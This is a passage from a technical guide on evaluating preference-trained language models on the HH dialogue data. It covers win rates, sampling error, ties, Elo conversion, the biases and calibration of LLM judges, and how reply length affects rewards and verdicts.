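Some methods are more sensitive to sampling temperature than others. On a summarisation task, Rafailov and colleagues found that PPO won 57 percent of comparisons at temperature 0, but its win rate dropped as low as the untrained base model's at high temperatures, while DPO was much more robust. A comparison at temperature 1 would therefore have made PPO look far worse than it was at its best.

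Choosing the temperature on the test prompts inflates the win rate, just as choosing the best of several snapshots does. If a policy's true win rate is 50 percent at each of five temperatures and a team measures each on a separate set of 500 prompts, the highest of the five measured rates will average 52.6 percent. Choosing the temperature on validation prompts removes the inflation.

The length limit is the largest number of tokens the policy may write in a reply. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization* allowed 256 tokens at temperature 0, while *Contrastive Activation-Guided Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation for Memory-Efficient LLM Alignment* allowed 512 at temperature 0.7. The average chosen reply in the helpful data has only 56 tokens, so either limit lets a policy write several times as much, and many judges favour longer replies. But a low limit can cut replies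 off mid-sentence. Every policy in a comparison should have the same limit, and the share of replies that reach it is worth reporting.

### Recent results on the HH data

The table gives the best or main result from six recent papers, with ties counted as half a win where the papers report them.

| Paper | Policy | Comparison reply | Judge | Prompts | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* | Pythia-2.8B | Held-out chosen reply | GPT-4 | Up to 348 tokens | 59.0% |
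| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Held-out chosen reply | Two judges | 200 | 96–98% |
| Afzali and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Starting policy | A reward model | Up to 512 tokens | 75.2% |
| *Contrastive Activation-Guided Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation* | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Starting policy | Qwen2.5-32B | 500 | 53.0% |
| *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization* | Llama-2-7B, 30% of labels flipped | Ordinary DPO on the same labels | GPT-5.1 | 800 | 80.4% |
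| Gao and colleagues | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Starting policy | GPT-4 | 500 whole dialogues | 82.8% |

The win rates in the last column are not a fair ranking of these policies because their opponents differed. The 80.4 percent was measured against an opponent trained on deliberately corrupted labels, and the 96 to 98 percent against replies written in 2022. The policy with 53.0 percent faced its own starting policy, and its researchers wanted to save memory without losing quality, so a small gain was a success.

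That last policy's win rate also varied with the opponent. With the same 500 prompts and the same judge, the policy won 53.0 percent against its starting policy, 50.6 percent against ordinary DPO and 56.8 percent against MeZO, an earlier memory-saving method.

The first row needs a closer look, because *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* describes its comparison in two ways. The heading of its results table says that the opponent was the chosen reply, while the text says that GPT-4 compared the outputs of the initial and the trained models. The reported win rates were:

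| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 46.2% |
| PPO | 45.5% |
| Best-of-N | 49.0% |
| DPO | 51.5% |
| The paper's own method | 59.0% |

The table heading is very probably right. The fine-tuned model is the initial model, so under the other reading its row would compare it with itself, which would be strange to report and should give about 50 percent. The reported 46.2 percent doesn't rule out that reading, because chance alone could produce it from a true 50 percent on a few hundred prompts. But 46.2 percent is about what a small model that imitates the chosen replies should score against them, and DPO again scores just above 50 percent, as it did for Rafailov and colleagues.

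The size of the claimed improvement over the initial model depends on which opponent the new method was compared with. If the opponent was the initial model, the new method beats it 59 percent of the time. If the opponent was the chosen reply, the Bradley–Terry model implies that the new method would beat the initial model about 63 percent of the time. The new method also needs more computation per answer, because it adjusts five candidate replies in the direction that raises the learned reward and returns the one that scores highest, whereas the DPO policy writes a single reply.

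PPO did slightly worse than supervised fine-tuning here and also failed in the DPO experiment. Since Anthropic's own PPO policies improved a great deal on the same kind of data, these results probably reflect the difficulty of tuning PPO more than what it can achieve.

### Sampling error and ties

A test set is a sample of the prompts that people might send, so its win rate has a margin of error. Without ties, the standard error of a win rate $W$ on $n$ prompts is

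$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{W(1-W)}{n}}$$

and the 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. For a win rate of 55 percent on 500 prompts, the standard error is 2.2 points and the interval runs from 50.6 to 59.4 percent. The policy is probably better than its opponent, but the data fit a negligible advantage as well as a substantial one. With 200 prompts the interval would be 48.1 to 61.9 percent, and a margin of two points takes about 2,400 prompts.

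The formula assumes independent prompts. Prompts from the same conversation share most of their text, and a policy that handles the topic poorly may lose on all of them. Taking one prompt from each conversation avoids this dependence.

Ties are common when the judge sees each pair twice, with the replies in reverse order the second time, and researchers count inconsistent verdicts as ties. *Contrastive Activation-Guided Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation* used this method, and its ranking depends on how ties are counted. It compared both policies below with the same starting policy.

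| | The paper's method | Ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Wins | 34.6% | 26.6% |
| Ties | 36.8% | 55.0% |
| Losses | 28.6% | 18.4% |
| Win rate with ties as half a win | 53.0% | 54.1% |
| Win rate with ties left out | 54.7% | 59.1% |

The paper's method has more wins, but ordinary DPO scores higher when ties are left out or counted as half a win. DPO probably changed the model less, which would produce more near-identical replies and therefore more ties. Leaving ties out exaggerates DPO's advantage because it ignores the 55 percent of prompts on which the judge found no consistent difference. Counting wins alone treats a tie as a loss. Counting a tie as half a win is the best single summary, and publishing the shares of wins, ties and losses lets readers calculate the other two measures.

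*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization* has the same problem. With 40 percent of the training labels flipped, a loss function called rDPO had the highest win rate, 41.4 percent against 40.6 percent for the paper's own method. When ties counted as half a win, the paper's method led by 62.0 to 61.1 percent. Each figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so neither ranking is reliable.

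With ties as half a win, and with $w$ and $l$ for the shares of wins and losses, the standard error becomes

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{w + l - (w-l)^2}{4n}}$$

For the table above, this gives 53.0 percent with a margin of 3.5 points for the paper's own method and 54.1 percent with a margin of 2.9 for ordinary DPO. Ordinary DPO therefore improved on the starting policy fairly clearly. The evidence is weak for the paper's own method, which the paper also describes as an improvement, because its interval runs from 49.5 to 56.5 percent and so includes 50 percent.

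### Comparing two methods on the same prompts

Suppose policy A wins 60 percent of 500 comparisons with the held-out replies and policy B wins 55 percent. If we treat the two results as independent, the 5-point difference has a margin of error of 6.1 points and looks inconclusive.

But both policies answered the same prompts, and some prompts are easy for both or hard for both. A *paired comparison* uses only the prompts on which the results differ. If A won and B lost on $a$ prompts, and B won and A lost on $b$, the difference is $(a-b)/n$ and its standard error is

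$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{a + b - \frac{(a-b)^2}{n}}$$

If $a = 50$ and $b = 25$, the difference is still 5 points, but the margin shrinks to 3.4 points and A is clearly ahead. If $a = 125$ and $b = 100$, the margin is 5.9 points and the result remains unclear. The two win rates are the same in both cases, so readers can't calculate the margin unless the researchers publish the verdict on each prompt.

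None of these margins accounts for variation between training runs. Two runs with the same data and settings but different random seeds produce different policies. Afzali and colleagues report a single run of each experiment because of the cost, and *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization* lists a single seed. If three runs of one method have win rates of 52, 55 and 58 percent, the average is 55, but with so few runs the 95 percent interval is about 47.5 to 62.5. Adding test prompts to a single run narrows the interval for that policy but doesn't show how much another run would differ. A team with a fixed budget that wants to make a claim about a method will often do better with three runs and 500 prompts than with one run and 1,500.

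### Converting a win rate to Elo points

Under the Bradley–Terry model, each win rate corresponds to a gap in reward, and Elo points are the same gap on a different scale:

$$\text{reward gap} = \ln\frac{W}{1-W}, \qquad \text{Elo gap} = 400 \log_{10}\frac{W}{1-W} \approx 174 \times \text{reward gap}$$

| Win rate | Reward gap | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 35 |
| 57% | 0.28 | 49 |
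| 60% | 0.41 | 70 |
| 73% | 1.0 | 174 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 382 |
| 98% | 3.9 | 676 |

Anthropic's policy was about 49 Elo points ahead of the human writers. The margin of error also needs converting. The 55 percent win rate on 500 prompts becomes 35 Elo points, with an interval from 4 to 66.

Elo points are useful because they add up, so two policies' results against a common opponent predict how they would do against each other, even if nobody has compared them directly. *Contrastive Activation-Guided Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation* contains enough comparisons to test this on HH prompts. The predictions below use only each policy's win rate against the starting policy.

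| Match | Predicted win rate | Measured win rate |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's method against ordinary DPO | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| The paper's method against MeZO | 58.7% | 56.8% |
| Ordinary DPO against MeZO | 59.8% | 57.8% |

All three predictions are within two points, well inside the sampling error. But the conversion works best when policies come from the same model and are close in quality, as these were.

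Win rate is a poor measure near 100 percent. On Nguyen and colleagues' 200 prompts, a win rate of 96 percent means eight losses and 98 percent means four. That difference of four prompts equals 124 Elo points, more than the gap between win rates of 50 and 65 percent. The confidence interval for 98 percent is about 95 to 99 percent, which spans roughly 300 Elo points. The only real remedy is to compare the policy with a stronger opponent.

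### When only a direct comparison will do

Adding up Elo points assumes that preferences are *transitive*, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Averages over many prompts can break this rule even when the judge is consistent on each prompt. For example, a judge might rank the replies of two policies and the held-out reply on 100 prompts as follows.

| Number of prompts | Best reply | Second | Worst |
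|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Policy B | Policy A | Held-out |
| 15 | Policy A | Held-out | Policy B |
| 40 | Held-out | Policy B | Policy A |

Out of 100 prompts, policy A beats the held-out reply on 60, policy B beats the held-out reply on 45, and B beats A on 85. Most papers would report that A is better by 15 points, even though B usually wins when the two are compared directly. The majority preferences also form a cycle, since A beats the held-out reply, the held-out reply beats B, and B beats A.

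In a less extreme case, policy A might give short, safe answers that are slightly better than the held-out 2022 replies on most prompts, while policy B gives ambitious answers that are excellent when they work and worse than those replies when they don't. A could then have the higher win rate, because a slight improvement counts as much as a large one.

Rafailov and colleagues explain that a *von Neumann winner* is a policy that wins at least half the time on average against any other policy. In a cycle, no single option qualifies, but a random mixture does. Here the mixture would use A's reply 10 percent of the time, B's 20 percent and the held-out reply 70 percent. This is a sound definition of "best", but it has little practical use because held-out replies exist only for the test prompts.

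Showing that one method is better than another requires a direct comparison of the two policies, especially when their win rates against a common baseline are close or both near 100 percent. The held-out reply can stay in the test as a fixed reference. Four policies and the held-out replies make ten possible pairs, and judging each pair on 500 prompts in both orders takes 10,000 judgments. That number is practical with a language model as the judge, but far too many for a small panel of people.

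## Choosing a judge and checking it against people

A win rate is only as reliable as the judge's verdicts. Judges differ in cost, and some make the same mistakes that the policy learned in training.

| Judge | Cost | Errors shared with the training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | Paid time for every comparison | Many, if they skip fact-checking as Anthropic's workers did |
| Experts | The most per comparison, and few are available | Few, if they check facts, though they may want different things from ordinary users |
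| Language model | A small fee per comparison | Some, and more if a similar model labelled or cleaned the training pairs |
| Reward model trained on other data | Almost nothing | Some, because reward models often learn from the same few data sets |
| Reward model trained on the same pairs | Almost nothing | Nearly all the mistakes that the crowdworkers had in common |

If a comparison takes two minutes, three people who each judge 500 pairs need 50 hours in total. A language model can do the same work in an afternoon, which is why most recent papers use one.

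The last row of the table is the clearest case of shared error. Suppose training raises a policy's learned reward by 1 point, of which 0.5 is real quality, 0.3 comes from mistakes that most crowdworkers made, and 0.2 comes from quirks of this reward model. By that reward model's scores, the policy should beat its starting policy 73 percent of the time. A second reward model trained on different pairs from the same workers shares the workers' mistakes but not the quirks, so it predicts 69 percent. A careful person would prefer the trained policy 62 percent of the time.

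Language models share errors too. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that three recent models agreed with people on about 70 percent of comparisons and with each other on about 80 percent. If their errors were independent, they would agree with each other only 58 percent of the time. Random errors in the human labels may explain part of the gap. Three judges with independent errors, each right 89 percent of the time, would produce the same figures if 24 percent of the human labels were randomly wrong.

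*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three language models 84 cases that a cheap, specialised judge had confidently got wrong. The models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, when about 121 would have been expected. A majority vote among several models therefore removes much less error than it would if the models were independent.

### What the judge is asked

Papers that use the HH data put quite different questions to the judge.

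| Paper | What the prompt asks for | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | The more helpful reply | Not allowed |
| *Contrastive Activation-Guided Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation for Memory-Efficient LLM Alignment* | Helpfulness and harmlessness, with harmlessness "strictly required" | Allowed |
| Zhang and colleagues | The more helpful and harmless reply, with a page of further rules | Allowed |

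The second prompt makes harmlessness a requirement, so a refusal should beat a response with harmful instructions that would win under the first prompt. Under the third, the judge decides how to balance help against harm.

The additional rules in the third prompt matter mostly on ordinary requests. Detail counts as helpful only if it is relevant to the question, and length should not affect the verdict. If the person is about to end the conversation, a good reply lets it end. This last rule changes many verdicts in the HH data, where people often finish by saying thank you. A policy that answers "thanks" with three more paragraphs of advice might win under the first prompt but should lose under the third.

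A judge doesn't always apply the criterion in its prompt. In one of Rafailov and colleagues' examples, someone asks for a wealthy man's home address. The held-out reply gives some background on him, and the policy refuses. GPT-4 preferred the refusal for stressing privacy and the law, although the prompt asked only about helpfulness.

Zhang and colleagues also gave their human judges different instructions from GPT-4's. They told the people to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness, while GPT-4's prompt doesn't mention truthfulness. Since people decided the cases where GPT-4 was inconsistent, the published win rates mix two standards.

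Small changes to the wording of a judge's prompt can shift the direction of its errors without changing its accuracy much. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), models marked answers as right or wrong. Accuracy stayed between 96 and 97 percent with short and long prompts, but the share of errors in which the judge was too lenient fell from 81 percent with the basic prompt to 52 percent with the longest. Lowering the reasoning effort made almost no difference. Accuracy was only 62 to 66 percent on the ambiguous cases, which are most like a choice between two decent chatbot replies.

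### The human check behind the GPT-4 win rates

Many papers justify using GPT-4 as a judge by citing the human study in the DPO paper. Rafailov and colleagues asked 24 volunteers, mostly Stanford students with technical backgrounds, to judge 25 pairs of summaries each. Each pair compared a summary from PPO at temperature 0 with one from DPO, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or PPO at temperature 1. GPT-4 judged the same pairs with two prompts. With the simple prompt, it was asked which summary better covered the important points. With the concise prompt, it was also told to penalise unimportant detail.

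| | DPO | SFT | PPO, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate, people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Agreement, GPT-4 (simple) and people | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| Agreement, GPT-4 (concise) and people | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Agreement between two people | 65% | not measured | 87% |

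On the DPO comparison, GPT-4 with the concise prompt agreed with people 67 percent of the time, and people agreed with each other 65 percent of the time. The second figure comes from only about 125 pairs that two people judged, so its margin of error is about eight points. Within that margin, GPT-4 agreed with a person about as often as another person did.

But similar agreement doesn't guarantee a similar win rate. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 favoured PPO, while people and GPT-4 with the concise prompt favoured DPO. The simple prompt nevertheless had slightly higher agreement with people, 70 percent against 67. Agreement counts every error, whereas errors in opposite directions cancel out in a win rate. A judge that disagrees with people less often can therefore produce a less accurate win rate if its errors all favour the same policy. Even with the concise prompt, SFT's win rate was 11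 points below the human figure, which is too large a gap to be chance.

The study also used summaries, so it doesn't validate the dialogue results. A judge can check each point of a summary against the original post, but to judge dialogue it has to know whether the advice is true and whether it could hurt someone. Rafailov and colleagues give a dialogue example in which a person asks for 7 plus 2 and the held-out reply is "11". The policy's reply rambles but contains the right answer, yet GPT-4 chose "11" and called it accurate.

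### Agreement with people on HH conversations

*Amulet* (Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on conversations with at least four human messages from the helpful part of the HH test split. Each judge saw the two final replies in both orders and got credit only if it picked the human-preferred reply both times.

| Judge | Matches the human label |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 55.7% |
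| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.3% |
| Three reward models not trained on the HH data | 63.3–68.7% |

The scoring favours the reward models, which do much better here than the language models. A reward model gives each reply one score, so its preferences are always consistent. A reward model that guessed at random would score 50 percent, while a language model that guessed independently each time would score 25 percent.

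Ramnath and colleagues give the full breakdown for one of their own prompts, which has GPT-4o first identify what each message does, such as asking a question or giving thanks. With this prompt, GPT-4o was right on 59.8 percent of pairs, wrong on 24.3 percent and inconsistent on 15.9 percent. Counting each inconsistent verdict as half right gives a score of 67.8 percent, about level with the best reward model. If a quarter of the HH labels are randomly wrong, 67.8 percent agreement with the labels corresponds to a true accuracy of 86 percent.

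The researchers then added further prompts to settle the inconsistent cases. This raised the share of right verdicts by 4.3 points, to 64.1 percent, and the share of wrong verdicts by 6.6 points, to 30.9 percent, so the judge did no better than chance on the newly settled pairs. They noticed that the replies in many of these pairs were nearly equivalent or equally plausible. It is better to leave such pairs as ties than to force a verdict.

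Newer judges don't necessarily match human labels more often. In *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026), a recent open model with 30 billion parameters matched about 63 percent of human preferences on safety-related prompts and about the same share on a large set of chatbot conversations. Neither dataset is the HH data, but disagreement between people limits how often a judge can match the labels in the same way.

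### Position bias and judging in both orders

Language models often favour a reply because of its position in the prompt. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, people preferred the second reply almost exactly half the time, as they should when the order is random, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred it more than 60 percent of the time. If a judge always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, that rate means position alone decided at least 20 percent of its comparisons.

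Suppose position decides exactly 20 percent of comparisons, always in favour of the second reply, and the two policies are equally good. There are three ways to run the test:

- If the new policy always comes second, it wins 20 percent by position and half of the remaining 80 percent, for a win rate of 60 percent.
- If the order is random, its win rate averages 50 percent. The bias is gone, but a fifth of the verdicts are coin flips.
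- If the judge sees each pair in both orders and a contradiction counts as a tie, the result is 40 percent wins, 20 percent ties and 40 percent losses. The win rate is again 50 percent, and readers can see how often the judge had no stable opinion.

The third protocol costs twice as much and is usually worth it, but it doesn't recover the lost verdicts. If the new policy should win 60 percent of all pairs, the 20 percent of pairs that are ties would lower its measured win rate to 58 percent.

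*DIAL* (2026) cites evidence that position bias varies with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison, so a team shouldn't assume it is the same everywhere. Two policies close in quality will therefore produce more contradictions than a strong and a weak one.

Zhang and colleagues found GPT-4's position bias on the HH data serious enough to add human judges. When GPT-4's verdict changed after the two responses were swapped, or was a tie, three people judged the pair and the majority decided. This directs human effort to the hardest pairs, but it can't catch a mistake that GPT-4 makes in both orders. Having people also check a random sample of the consistent verdicts would show how common such mistakes are.

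### A judge's preference for its own style

A judge may also favour replies that resemble its own. This is hard to measure, because a strong model's replies may simply be better.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a baseline for separating a judge's self-preference from its difficulty with the questions. It takes questions that both the judge and another model of similar ability got wrong, then compares how often the judge prefers its own wrong answer to a good one with how often it prefers the other model's wrong answer to that same good one. If the figures were 30 and 27 percent, self-preference would account for three percentage points, and the other 27 would reflect the judge's difficulty with those questions.

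A judge can favor replies from any model in its own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) has judges from several families rate replies from several families. If every judge likes one family's replies, they are probably good, but if only the judge from that family likes them, the preference is probably bias.

A judge's preference for its own model family distorts HH results most when policies are compared with Anthropic's held-out replies. If a Qwen judge compares a Qwen policy with those replies, any bias toward Qwen's style raises the policy's win rate. *Contrastive Activation-Guided Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation for Memory-Efficient LLM Alignment* also used a Qwen judge, but both policies in each comparison started from the same Qwen model, so most of the bias should cancel.

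Two judges can match human labels equally often and still favor different kinds of replies, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found large differences in how strongly judges favored content that appeared in only one of the two replies, and only three of its four judges favored longer replies.

### Changing the judge changes the result

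*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* repeated the DPO paper's dialogue task with the same kind of policy, Pythia-2.8B, but used a newer judge, GPT-4o. After DPO on the real HH data, the policy won 38.7 percent of comparisons with the chosen replies, averaged over five training runs. The DPO paper had reported more than 50 percent, using a March 2023 version of GPT-4 as the judge.

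The runs varied by less than a point, so chance in training doesn't explain the difference. The judge may well explain much of it, but the judge's prompt and the training details changed too. The gain from DPO is more stable than the win rate itself. DPO added 6.7 points to the win rate after supervised fine-tuning here, and 5.3 points in *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow*, where the win rate was again above 50 percent.

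Judge size can affect a ranking even when everything else stays the same. *Contrastive Activation-Guided Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation for Memory-Efficient LLM Alignment* had two Qwen judges assess identical replies. These are the win rates against the starting policy, with a tie as half a win:

| Policy | 7-billion-parameter judge | 32-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's method | 53.9% | 53.0% |
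| Ordinary DPO | 52.3% | 54.1% |
| MeZO | 44.9% | 44.2% |

Both judges rank MeZO last by a wide margin. They disagree about which of the other two is better, but the gaps between those two are within sampling error.

A newer judge can also agree more closely with people. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged suggestions for improving websites and apps. Its agreement with people, corrected for chance, was 0.40. Adding one sentence that encouraged conservative judgments raised this to 0.48, and GPT-5.5 reached 0.59. Agreement between experts was 0.72. This task is very different from HH dialogue, but changing one sentence or the model version made a difference, so a paper should give the exact model version and the full prompt. It is also wise to save the replies so that a later judge can score old and new policies together.

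### Correcting a win rate for the judge's errors

If we know how often the judge is wrong in each direction, we can correct for it. Here *sensitivity* is how often the judge picks the policy's reply when people prefer it, and *specificity* is how often it picks the comparison reply when people prefer that one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that dates from 1978:

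$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

If people prefer the policy's reply on 50 of 100 prompts, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.7 correctly gives the policy 40 of those 50 wins and wrongly gives it 15 of the other 50. The observed win rate is 55 percent, and the formula recovers the true rate, $(0.55 + 0.7 - 1)/(0.8 + 0.7 - 1) = 0.5$.

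Unequal error rates can thus make a policy look better than its opponent when it isn't. When the error rates are equal, a real advantage looks smaller than it is. For example, if the judge is right 75 percent of the time whichever policy gave the better response, a policy with a true win rate of 60 percent will score only 55 percent.

Nobody knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity in advance, so the team needs a *calibration sample*, a set of pairs that both people and the judge have labelled. Uncertainty about the two error rates then widens the interval. With $p$ for the observed rate, $\theta$ for the corrected rate, $s_1$ for sensitivity and $s_0$ for specificity, the standard error is

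$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{s_1 + s_0 - 1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \theta^2\,\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{m_1} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{s_0(1-s_0)}{m_0}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of test prompts, $m_1$ is the number of calibration pairs on which people preferred the policy's reply, and $m_0$ is the number on which they preferred the comparison reply. The table below continues the example, with the calibration pairs split evenly, and leaves out the small adjustments that Lee and colleagues add for modest samples.

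| Evidence | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 judge verdicts, uncorrected | 55% | 4.4 points |
| 500 judge verdicts and 200 human labels | 50% | 14.8 points |
| 5,000 judge verdicts and 200 human labels | 50% | 12.2 points |
| 5,000 judge verdicts and 1,000 human labels | 50% | 6.0 points |
| 200 human labels alone | 50% | 6.9 points |

The uncorrected figure has a narrow interval that doesn't contain the true value. The last row shows that the team would have had a narrower interval than the correction gives if it had ignored the judge and reported the win rate from its 200 human labels. Lee and colleagues work out when the judge is worth including. For a true win rate near 50 percent, equal error rates and unlimited verdicts, their formula implies that the judge must be right about 85 percent of the time. The agreement rates above suggest that many judges of dialogue fall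 short of that.

*Prediction-powered inference* makes better use of a mediocre judge. It starts from the win rate in the human labels, then adjusts it according to whether the judge's win rate for the policy is higher or lower on those prompts than on the full test set. A tuned version would reduce the 6.9-point margin to about 6. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the two approaches and points out that a judge's error rate may depend on the difficulty of the example, which the simple formula ignores. But Lee and colleagues show that the older correction remains unbiased when the calibration sample is easier or harder for the policy than the test set, provided that the judge's two error rates stay the same, whereas the alternatives can become biased.

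The formula allows only two verdicts, so it doesn't fit the protocol in which contradictions count as ties. A simple fix is to measure how often people prefer the policy's reply for each verdict. Suppose the judge's verdicts are 50 percent wins, 20 percent ties and 30 percent losses, which gives a win rate of 60 percent when a tie counts as half a win. If people prefer the policy's reply in 70 percent of the wins, 50 percent of the ties and 30 percent of the losses, the corrected win rate is $0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.3$, or 54 percent.

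With far more labels, a program can learn finer corrections. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* adjusts the judge's confidence using a numerical summary of the two replies, which raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 points across five data sets. The gains were largest on sets with more than 50,000 human comparisons. On the smallest set, which had 709 comparisons, the method only matched the best simpler method.

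### When the judge's errors differ between policies

A correction measured on one policy can make the comparison with another policy worse. Suppose policies A and B both have a true win rate of 50 percent against the held-out replies, but the judge is biased toward B's style.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Specificity | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Observed win rate | 55% | 65% |
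| Corrected with A's error rates | 50% | 70% |
| Corrected with its own error rates | 50% | 50% |

The judge gives B a false lead of 10 points, and the borrowed correction doubles it to 20. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this problem makes comparisons between models more fragile than estimates for a single model.

There is good evidence that judges' errors depend on the model being judged. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models marked other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own family, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. It underrated stronger models because it sometimes marked their right answers wrong. Preference training could cause a similar problem in dialogue, because it changes a policy's style and may move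 it towards or away from the style the judge scores highly.

Each policy therefore needs its own calibration sample, ideally on the same prompts, with the labellers unaware of which policy wrote which reply. Two policies at 200 labels each require 400 human judgments. If the team only needs to know which policy is better, it should probably use all 400 to compare the two directly, which gives a margin of error of about five percentage points and needs no correction for the judge model's errors.

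## Testing whether longer answers explain the win rate

A policy that answers the basil question in 200 tokens when its opponent uses 40 may win because its advice is better or only because its answer is longer. The crowdworkers may have preferred longer replies, the reward model may have learned to treat length as a sign of quality, and the judge may prefer longer replies too. If all three are true, a policy can raise its win rate just by writing more.

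### From the labels to the reward model

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) reports that chosen replies in the HH data are only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7, with a standard deviation of about 74. Still, the longer reply was the chosen one in 58 percent of HH test pairs, according to *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025). Some of this preference for longer replies is probably not bias, because answering a question usually takes more words than dodging it.

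Reward models rely on length more than that 58 percent justifies. Zhao and colleagues split the HH test pairs by which reply was longer. The "corrected" rows show results for their own method, described below.

| Reward model | All pairs | Chosen reply longer | Rejected reply longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, corrected | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
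| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma2-9B, corrected | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

When people had preferred the shorter reply, the ordinary Gemma model did worse than guessing.

An earlier, often cited correlation between reward and reply length is weaker than the paper reporting it suggests. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) scored 4,000 replies with a reward model trained on the HH data and called the correlation strong. But the coefficients in their appendix, for three reward models on HH test data, are only 0.18 to 0.39. Even at 0.39, length accounts for only about 15 percent of the variation in reward.

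Reward can correlate much more strongly with length on the policy's own replies than on existing ones, so a team that checks its reward model only on test pairs will miss the effect. Park and colleagues examined the reward implied by a DPO policy and found little or no link with length on the HH pairs. On replies the policy wrote itself, length explained 30 to 46 percent of the variation in that reward.

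The harmless part of the data tends to favor shorter replies instead. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and found that its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, probably because a short refusal is often harmless. Training with PPO against that reward model did not lengthen the replies.

### A reward based on length alone

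Singhal and colleagues also ran the most striking experiment on this question. They replaced the learned reward in PPO with

$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1\right|$$

which is highest when a reply has exactly $L$ tokens, whatever it says. They did this on three data sets. WebGPT has questions answered from the web, with human labels, and Stack has technical questions, with labels from users' votes. The third, RLCD, is the closest to the HH data because it starts from Anthropic's prompts. However, a language model wrote both replies in each RLCD pair, one of them under instructions such as to be unhelpful, and those instructions decided the label. No crowdworker compared the replies.

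The table gives win rates against the starting policy on 500 prompts, with language models standing in for human judges.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| PPO with the length reward, no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight replies | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The first two rows differ by no more than sampling error. In these tests, the learned reward gave no measurable improvement over a target length.

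The last two rows rule out the possibility that the judge simply picks the longer reply. On RLCD, the longest of eight replies averaged 117 tokens and won 52 percent of the time, while the policy trained on the length reward averaged 98 tokens and won 64 percent. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages padding and repetition, so the policy has to reach its target length by being more descriptive. If so, some of the gain in win rate may reflect better replies.

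They also grouped replies into 20-token bands by length and compared rewards before and after ordinary PPO within each band. Only 27 percent of the gain in reward remained on RLCD and 2 percent on WebGPT, compared with 53 percent on Stack.

### Length and win rate on the HH data

Park and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on the HH data and had GPT-4 compare its replies to 256 prompts with the chosen replies in the data. The DPO replies were about twice as long as those in the data. Most of this growth came in the first tenth of an epoch, when the replies became nearly twice as long as the starting policy's and the win rate peaked. Length and KL divergence then kept rising, but the win rate did not improve further. This may explain why the win rate in the original DPO experiment also peaked early.

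Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, compared nine methods on the same data and base model. GPT-4 judged each policy against the supervised fine-tuned model on 256 prompts. These are seven of the nine:

| Method | Win rate | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DPO plus imitation of the chosen replies | 86.1% | 41 |
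| SamPO (their own method) | 82.8% | 113 |
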